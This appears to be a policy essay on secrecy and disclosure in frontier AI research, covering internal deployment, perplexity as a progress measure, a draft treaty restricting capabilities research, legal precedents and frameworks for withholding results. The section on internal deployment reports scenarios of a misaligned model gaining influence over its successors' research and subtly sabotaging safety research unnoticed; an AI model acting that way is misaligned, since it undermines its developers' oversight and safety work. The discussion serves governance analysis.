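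Until the documents appeared, outsiders could not tell what Google had tested for or what it had found, though the delay does not mean that the tests were inadequate. The newsletter article *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately when a company finds that its model can help people make new biological weapons. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in the article, wants companies to disclose such abilities on discovery instead of waiting for a product launch. Waiting leaves society less time for the preparation that Toner wants.

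A company could brief officials and specialists privately, giving them time to act without alerting criminals. This is probably better than a public announcement for a specific biological danger. It works less well for questions such as whether AI development is going too fast, because legislators have to debate those in public and voters need to be able to judge the answers. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's public report in August would have underestimated how fast its research was accelerating. California and the European Union now require some disclosure of the risks of frontier AI.

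### Knowledge and power in a few firms

In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) describes a mid-2026 meeting in San Francisco where researchers and executives worried that too much talent, computing power and data were gathering in a few closed laboratories. The meeting's organiser, Andy Konwinski, considered open research important for democracy as well as for the field.

Secrecy further concentrates AI expertise within companies because people can learn an unpublished method only by working for a company that uses it. Universities then have less to teach, and governments have fewer independent experts to consult. Scientific influence is already very uneven among the unicorns (private startups valued at $1 billion or more). The top 5% received over 90% of the citations that Ioannidis's team counted, and OpenAI alone nearly 40%. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, only eight had written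 five or more of the papers that qualified for the study.

The best reply is that publication would do little to redistribute power and would mainly strengthen the other large companies. A university that knew all the secret training methods would still lack the chips to use them at full scale, and Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep their lead even when everyone has the same methods.

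That reply works better for building frontier models than for overseeing them. A regulator doesn't need a data centre to understand why a training method is risky, but does need to know that the method exists. People who fear misaligned AGI may still accept the concentration of power in exchange for having fewer developers. They are then trusting those few developers with AGI, while secrecy hides much of the evidence that would show whether the trust is justified.

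### Models that run only inside a company

A company can use a model for its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, called this "internal deployment" in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The report describes how a misaligned system could gain influence over the research that produces its successors. It also warns that automated research could give one company enormous power before governments or the public noticed.

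By November 2026, internal deployment was extensive. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-assessments may be much too high, but they suggest that staff relied heavily on a system the public had never seen.

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may have been more willing to talk.

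Keeping a model internal reduces misuse because fewer people can use it. It also makes problems harder to notice, since there are no customers to complain and no academics running their own tests. Break-ins such as the Hugging Face attack have outside victims who can report them, but there would be no such victims if a model subtly sabotaged safety research inside its own company.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. These precautions may help, but outsiders can't judge them without knowing which models are running, what the companies use them for and what their tests have found. A company could disclose all of that to an evaluator, and much of it to the public, without releasing the model.

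### Has any leader used its lead to slow down?

The strongest defence of secrecy is that it can make up for all these losses by giving a careful developer a lead long enough for Bostrom's six months of safety work.

Anthropic should be the most favourable case for withholding research, given its stated reasons for doing so. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. METR, which was gathering its data at the time, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in the document for its stock-market listing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

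The delay to pretraining is some evidence on the other side, but Anthropic delayed it for security reasons and did not say in its statement to Axios how long the delay lasted. A pause after a security failure is weak evidence because a company might need one whether it was ahead or behind. No leading developer has publicly shown that it gained a secure lead through secrecy and then used that lead to slow down.

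Perhaps no developer has ever had a secure lead. Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, which is what a leading developer would do if it thought rivals would overtake it during a pause. Anthropic might also have gone even faster without its concern for safety. So the argument is more untested than refuted, and anyone who relies on it should want a way to see how large a developer's lead is and how fast the developer is moving.

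### What OpenAI disclosed about its progress

OpenAI has proposed log-perplexity as a measure that could help. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote its late-2026 post on pretraining, "Perplexity and Intelligence".

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it assigns a probability to every possible successor. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

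*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive correct tokens. Their product is 0.1, so the log-perplexity *L* is −(ln 0.1)/3 = 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, here 2.15, which is the uncertainty of choosing at random between slightly more than two options. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero. Researchers measure log-perplexity on text kept out of the training data.

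The scores below are from OpenAI. The perplexities and average probabilities are calculated from them using natural logarithms, as is conventional. The average is a geometric mean.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
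| **A later internal model** | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| **Possible future models** | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The test text is OpenAI's own computer code, because the company relies most on scores from that code. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the comparison, since their training data made their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability.

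OpenAI is willing to publish the figures even though they are valuable to competitors, which is evidence of a safety motive. OpenAI may also benefit from a standard based on a measure it already uses.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that combines perplexity with other measurements. They would specify in advance what they must achieve in understanding and monitoring AI before passing that limit, and further limits would follow. He also wants shared rules for evaluating these models and testing the arguments for their safety before developers first use them. These rules could cover internal deployment. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit and no date.

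Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, described this as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic had not published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote about the proposal. He thought securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its listing would end.

### Objections to perplexity as a limit

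Companies can't yet compare most of their scores because they use different test texts and their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another divides it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the file equally well, but the first looks better because its log-perplexity is lower. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which would be 0.29 for both. Developers would still need a common test text. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it had access to OpenAI's text and used the same tokens.

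Perplexity also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though they were almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pachocki recognises the problem, which is presumably why he wants other measurements too.

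A better score does not guarantee a more accurate model either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 nine times and 0.01 once, so it is right nine times and its log-perplexity is 0.92. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 seven times and 0.45 three times, so it is right only seven times. Its log-perplexity is still better, at 0.60, because it never gives the correct answer a very low probability.

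The scores also don't show which abilities will appear. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a commenter cites the writer Gwern's view that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard test text. Mowshowitz asks how much of the jump in mathematical ability came from better pretraining, since many other things were improving at the same time. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a result of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits the amount of test data was small.

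These are good reasons not to make perplexity the only limit on development. They matter less if people use perplexity to track one company's progress over time. A sudden improvement would then give an evaluator reason to investigate, even if nobody knew what the new model could do.

### Publishing measurements without methods

OpenAI's figures show that pretraining improved steeply during 2026, but the post does not include the model sizes, training data or new algorithms a rival would need to reproduce the improvement. A rival does learn how far behind it is and that large improvements are still possible, which might encourage it to spend more on looking for them. Publishing results without methods is close to what Christiano favoured when he argued for better public knowledge of what models can do.

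The more a measurement explains about AI progress, the harder it is to publish without revealing how that progress was made. METR could publish its overall estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, but its full analysis also estimated how much came from computation, data and algorithms. That breakdown would help legislators judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue, but competitors could also use it to decide where to invest.

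Companies could reasonably publish the overall scores and give the breakdown to independent evaluators and governments. The evaluators should also check the published scores. OpenAI's test text is private, so most outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and a company that wanted to appear to be slowing down could choose a text on which its new models improved little.

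## Could the publication of capabilities research be halted altogether?

Pachocki's proposal would let each company decide which of its methods to publish, whereas in a general halt governments would decide for everyone. The most complete plan for a halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in November 2025. It aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which the drafters think may take decades. The ban on publishing is one clause in a system that would also control computer chips, large training runs and the research itself.

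### What the draft treaty would restrict

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

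Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but include them because better methods would undermine the limits on computation. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² calculations, which needs no approval, could match a run of 10²⁴ today in about 4.2 years. At a factor of six, the more recent central estimate, it would take about 2.6 years. They also worry about sudden jumps, and about approaches unlike today's that might need far less computing power.

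Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the computation needed to build it
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or otherwise evade the limits on computation
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under the treaty, research for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. A team could still publish a better system for reading X-rays, so the treaty would not halt all capabilities research.

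A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out prohibited research. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, subject to a veto by the Executive Council.

The draft would bar member countries from sharing prohibited research or helping anyone with it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long so that nobody can escape the ban by splitting a project between countries. If a company in one country employed someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each government would have to stop the part within its borders.

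Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This is plausible for academics, who need both grants and papers. It is less plausible for the leading companies, which pay for their own research and already keep much of it secret. Scher and colleagues also want researchers to have a secure way to report prohibited discoveries they make by accident. They cite a centre founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, as a precedent for keeping experts employed.

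### Discoveries that need few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how far limits on chips alone would slow the search for better methods. Barnett, who also helped to draft the treaty, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. From the original papers, he estimated how much computation the experiments for each innovation had used and how powerful the hardware was. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half.

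Eight H100s are half the number that the treaty would let people own without monitoring. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations in total, which is 1/250 of the treaty's lower limit for a single run. Chip controls like these would not have prevented the discovery of the transformer, the most important in the field's recent history.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They include only published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests at larger scale. They also leave out the secret methods of closed companies and the use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips might have found ways to make the same discoveries with less computing power.

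Research also requires more and more computation. Among innovations that used a significant amount, computation rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide. Chip controls might then slow research more than they would have in the past.

### How inspectors would check

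Scher's 2026 study sorts 28 verification mechanisms into four groups. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a rogue academic with few resources.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples | A major difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret projects** | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations | Research on a small number of chips leaves few physical traces |
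| **Known high-risk organisations** | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, review before publication | Inspectors need to know that they are seeing all the work |
| **Use of known chips** | 5 | Checks for new methods in training runs | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| **Spread of models and knowledge** | 3 | Better security for algorithms and data | An important secret may be short enough to remember |

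Researchers doing controlled work would submit their results to inspectors before publication, and the inspectors would check that they contained nothing prohibited. AI systems could do some of the screening. Computer scientists who develop their code in public would have to stop doing so for high-risk work. Scher ranks this mechanism eighth in priority out of the 12 in its group. It would catch honest mistakes, but someone knowingly breaking the law would not submit the evidence.

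A ban on publication is easier to enforce than a ban on research, because inspectors can find illegal papers by reading what appears online. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. But a ban would remove useful evidence. Soviet physicists inferred that America had a bomb project when its leading physicists stopped publishing. If every AI researcher had to stop publishing, inspectors could not treat one laboratory's silence as a sign of secret work.

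Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. He suggests as a model the US financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The hardest problem is secret data centres. Inspectors could stop a hidden team from using its discoveries on monitored chips, but not on chips they did not know about. If AI systems could do the research, such a team would no longer need many human experts, any of whom might report it.

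Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, how much a ban would slow progress depends on how strongly progress responds to effort. The table shows how long it would take for a run of 10²² calculations to match what a run of 10²⁴ achieves today, assuming that methods improved 3-fold a year before the ban.

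| Research effort that remains | If progress is proportional to effort | If progress is proportional to the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| **10%** | 42 years | 13 years |
| **1%** | 419 years | 42 years |

In the last column, research has diminishing returns, so a tenth of the effort still produces about a third of the progress. The times are illustrations, not forecasts, and automated research could shorten them all. But they show that a ban might have to remove far more than 90% of the effort to last for the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind.

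### What US law allows

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. This includes information produced by a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. The United States has no equivalent law for AI methods.

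The courts have never settled whether the doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked the article, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom, while a mistaken ruling in its favour might contribute to nuclear war. Others then published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided the question.

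The government would probably find it harder to block a paper on a cheaper way to train AI than the hydrogen bomb article in the *Progressive* case. Everyone in that case agreed that hydrogen bombs existed and could destroy cities, whereas experts disagree about whether AGI would be catastrophic. American courts are also very reluctant to let the government forbid a publication in advance.

*Bernstein v. United States* concerned computer code, which AI researchers often publish with their papers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, when the government required an export licence for strong encryption. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. In 1999, two of the three judges who heard the government's appeal found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew their opinion to rehear the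 case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

These rulings do not protect every release of software, because the government can still regulate some of what code does when it runs. It is less clear how the rulings would apply to a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that people can't read the way they read a program. A paper that explains a training method in words is much closer to ordinary scientific speech, so it has a stronger claim to protection.

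Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions. Scher and colleagues report that agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. The law does little to stop AI researchers who publish without seeking a patent.

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. But the main export regulations generally exclude published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. A company may therefore need a licence to send a controlled method privately to one foreign engineer, but not to publish it for anyone to read. Under a 1985 presidential directive, if federally funded fundamental research has to stay secret, the government should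 classify it.

Recent changes to export controls have mostly concerned models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. In 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Unlike access to a hosted model, which a company can switch off, a method cannot be withdrawn once thousands of people have read it.

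Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, but somebody would almost certainly challenge it in court. A treaty would not avoid this problem, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements do not override constitutional rights. The government has more freedom to choose which research it funds, as it did with dangerous biology experiments in July 2026. Restricting funding, as the treaty's drafters suggest, would therefore be legally safer than restricting publication.

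### China and the European Union

China's government has broader powers. Its law on state secrets covers science and technology, and since 2020 its list of technologies that need an export licence has included some AI methods, such as those for personalised recommendations. But the government has not visibly used these powers to stop leading laboratories from publishing. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published descriptions of their reasoning methods in January 2025.

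The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates systems and models that companies sell or put into use. It exempts those developed solely for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained them and give regulators the documents on request, but this duty does not require them to keep their methods secret. The EU's export rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of scientific research. A general halt would therefore need new law in Europe too.

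### The calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison reports that it had 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki, Sutskever and Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that any laboratory that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

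In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

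Between the two essays, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

None of these commitments is about publishing or sharing methods. Amodei comes closest to the subject when he discusses China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. These would make it harder to steal or copy what a company keeps private, but would not limit what it publishes. He wants safety techniques to be made public so that other companies can adopt them.

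The omission matters because a slowdown at the frontier gives other developers time to catch up, and they will do so faster if they can read the leaders' methods. The companies may see little need for a rule, since they already withhold most of what would help a rival. An agreement between competitors to withhold research could also violate competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

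Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not limit internal deployment.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

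### Would a halt achieve its purpose?

If governments banned only publication, every laboratory could continue its research in secret. That might slow the field, but it would increase the leading companies' advantage, because universities and open developers would lose their main way of building on each other's work. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by banning the research too, but their plan therefore depends far more on defining and detecting that research.

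It would be hard to say which research was illegal. The researchers who introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation between European languages, which looks like a specific application. Under Article VIII, their work might have been legal unless a reviewer had foreseen that it would improve AI in general. Small experiments might not have revealed this, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

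The drafters would have the Research Controls division rule on doubtful cases and revise the categories, much as a US agency does for nuclear secrets. This would settle disputes but would not help reviewers predict what a method will lead to. Scher describes such prediction as inherently difficult, and he leaves the question of what to prohibit outside his study. Reviewers afraid of letting the next transformer through would probably ban too much, including safety methods such as RLHF that also make models more useful.

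Enforcement would intrude on many people's lives. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and governments would track where they worked. Scher also lists polygraph tests, which he notes scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening, and monitoring software on work computers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

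They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main conferences and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly track the companies' staff, but not everyone else who might make an important discovery with a few chips.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. The treaty's drafters acknowledge the risk but think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Their reply assumes that superintelligence can be built fairly soon and will obey its owners. People who regard AI as a normal technology would think these powers impose definite intrusions to protect against a speculative danger.

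Countries outside the treaty could also gain from it. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose denying chips to countries that stay out and imposing sanctions on any that try to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb those countries' facilities. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large collections of chips.

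These measures would work best against a country that depends on imported chips. Barnett thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries, because existing chips are probably sufficient for that work. A non-member could therefore improve its methods for years with modest hardware and need fewer chips when it tried to build a powerful system. The threat of force is also dangerous, because a government might attack a country it wrongly suspected.

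The treaty looks weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to break it. All members of the Executive Council would have to approve an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could apparently block one on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They outline a gradual plan that begins with transparency and regular contact between the United States and China, and reaches negotiations over research restrictions only in its third stage. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Scher and colleagues would start with measures of this kind, but a hotline deals with accidents and does not limit research.

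## When is withholding a particular result justified?

Governments show little sign of agreeing on a general halt, so authors, editors and companies have to decide whether to withhold each result. They can apply two tests, one for misuse and one for AGI. A result is a candidate for withholding under the misuse test if it would help people who mean harm more than it would help everyone else. It is a candidate under the AGI test if it would help developers build a system that nobody can control, or leave them less time to learn how to control it.

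### Seven considerations

| Consideration | Question | Withholding is easier to justify when |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | How bad is the worst realistic harm? | Many people could die, or nobody could undo the damage |
| **Added knowledge** | What could readers do with the paper that they can't do already? | The paper supplies a step that readers lack |
| **Specificity** | Is the result useful mainly for causing harm? | It has few legitimate uses |
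| **Defence** | Can anyone protect the people at risk? | Nobody has a defence yet |
| **Rediscovery time** | How soon would others find it? | The delay is long enough for someone to use it |
| **Benefits lost** | Who would go without the knowledge? | Few people need the part in question |
| **Vetted access** | Could those people get it privately? | They are few and easy to identify |

An author can't decide by counting the rows that favour withholding, because one answer may be decisive. If attackers already know everything in a paper, withholding it prevents no harm, however terrible the weapon it describes.

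Whether withholding a result is worthwhile depends partly on how soon others would publish it, which is easy to misjudge. Suppose publication would cause 6 units of harm and 2 units of benefit a year. If others would publish the result in six months, withholding it until then prevents 3 units of harm and loses 1 of benefit, a net gain of 2. If they would publish in one month, it prevents 0.5 and loses 0.17, a net gain of 0.33. The ratio of harm prevented to benefit lost is the same, but if the work of reviewing the paper and arranging the delay is equivalent to losing 0.4 units of benefit, only the six-month delay is worthwhile. A month may also be too short for anyone to prepare a defence.

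### The Misuse Chain and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into stages called the Misuse Chain. Someone obtains a capability and misuses it, the misuse harms people by some route, and others respond. To reduce email fraud, for example, a developer can restrict access to the model that writes the messages, an email provider can filter them out, and the police can prosecute the sender.

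Withholding a result means intervening at the start of the chain leading to misuse, before anyone knows who will use the knowledge or for what. A later measure, such as an email filter, can examine the message itself. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer later measures. They expect limits on the spread of algorithmic insights to be blunt, though sometimes justified.

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They assess a measure by multiplying two ratios:

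Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of the harm the measure prevents divided by the share of the benefit it destroys. (The paper's prose inverts this second ratio, but its equation uses the version here.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost. A measure is worthwhile if this product is above 1, leaving aside the cost of carrying it out.

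Suppose publishing a paper on voice cloning would cause 20 units of harm and 100 of benefit, a Value Ratio of 0.2. Withholding only the ready-to-use code would prevent 60% of the harm (12 units) and lose 5% of the benefit (5 units). The Targetedness Ratio is then 12, and the product of the two ratios is 2.4. Withholding the whole paper would prevent 70% of the harm (14 units) but lose 60% of the benefit (60 units), so the product falls to 0.23. The researchers should therefore withhold the code and publish the rest.

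In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell list three conditions that favour restricting a capability, and they do not insist on all three:

1. The harm from misuse would be especially large.
2. Measures later in the chain would not be enough by themselves.
3. Someone can restrict access in a targeted way, with little effect on legitimate users.

The third condition matters less when there is hardly any legitimate use to protect. The framework's example is DeepNude, a program that removed people's clothes from photographs. But the framework covers only deliberate harm, so it can't settle the AGI test.

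### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers sometimes argue that withholding a risky result would make no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They do take into account the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves, which no agreement among researchers could prevent.

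If five laboratories all find the same method useful to criminals, each may expect another to publish, conclude that its own paper will add nothing, and publish. Their predictions would then come true, but only because they all reasoned the same way. If they had all asked what the whole field should do, the method might have stayed private. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) adds that researchers who abstain can set an example for others, while the excuse that someone else will do it weakens everyone's sense of responsibility.

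This reply is weaker when the others will not follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their resources between research, safety and customers. When they all put half their resources into research, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory almost stops its research, its rivals reduce theirs only to 35% of their resources, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The model is about research effort, not publication, and the percentages depend on its assumptions. But it gives a reason to expect that one group's restraint would help, though much less than a rule that everyone followed.

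A rule for the whole field can depend on what others do. For example, every group could agree to withhold a certain kind of result until somebody else publishes it. An author who wanted to publish would then have to point to a published paper instead of guessing what rivals know. Joliot's team made that guess about fission in 1939 and was badly wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful results can also appear too often when every group sincerely wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose ten groups discover the same harmful result, and each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For *N* groups that each make this mistake with probability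 *p*, the chance is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*

| Groups with the result | Chance that at least one publishes (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| **1** | 10% |
| **5** | 41% |
| **10** | 65% |
| **20** | 88% |
| **50** | 99.5% |

In effect, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same argument, they would all publish or all withhold, and the chance would remain 10%. Real groups' mistakes are probably partly correlated, since the groups read much of the same literature.

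Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. The groups could share their evidence and reasoning, although describing a dangerous result to nine other groups may itself spread it. A group that can't consult the others could set a higher standard for publishing, because its decision to publish matters only if all the others have decided against it. In one version of their model, if only one group has the result, it should publish whenever it estimates that the benefits exceed the harms. If four groups have it, each should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

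They could also vote. If ten groups each have an independent 0.1 chance of misjudging a harmful result, the chance that a majority of at least six misjudge it is about 1 in 7,000. Scientists have sometimes made such decisions collectively. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. In the early 2000s a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information especially open to misuse.

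Giving every reviewer a veto, on the other hand, would block too many harmless papers. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless one dangerous, they will block about 65% of harmless papers. A review board should therefore decide by majority. One group acting alone can also do a lot of good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if a single state learned how to align AI and shared the solution, other states would probably adopt it.

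*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises the proposal to defer to the group by citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues in the original paper that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would apparently have kept quiet if he had followed the likely majority view of people with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissidents' successes better than their failures, and that the vote could include outsiders.

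The point about outsiders matters for AI because a company's employees might vote to hide evidence that their own model is dangerous, even though most of the public would want to know. Deferring to other specialists makes more sense for a method that only specialists can use.

### Four results under the two tests

| Result | Misuse test | AGI test |
|---|---|---|
| **A method for designing toxic molecules** | Publish the warning, withhold the molecules and the altered program | No reason to withhold |
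| **A general saving in training cost** | Publish | Withhold if it is large, new to the leading laboratories and hard to rediscover |
| **An interpretability method that might also speed up capabilities research** | Publish | Publish if it mainly detects problems, share privately first if it suggests better designs |
| **A measurement of a dangerous capability** | Publish the score after a warning period, withhold the test questions | Publish the score, keep some tests private |

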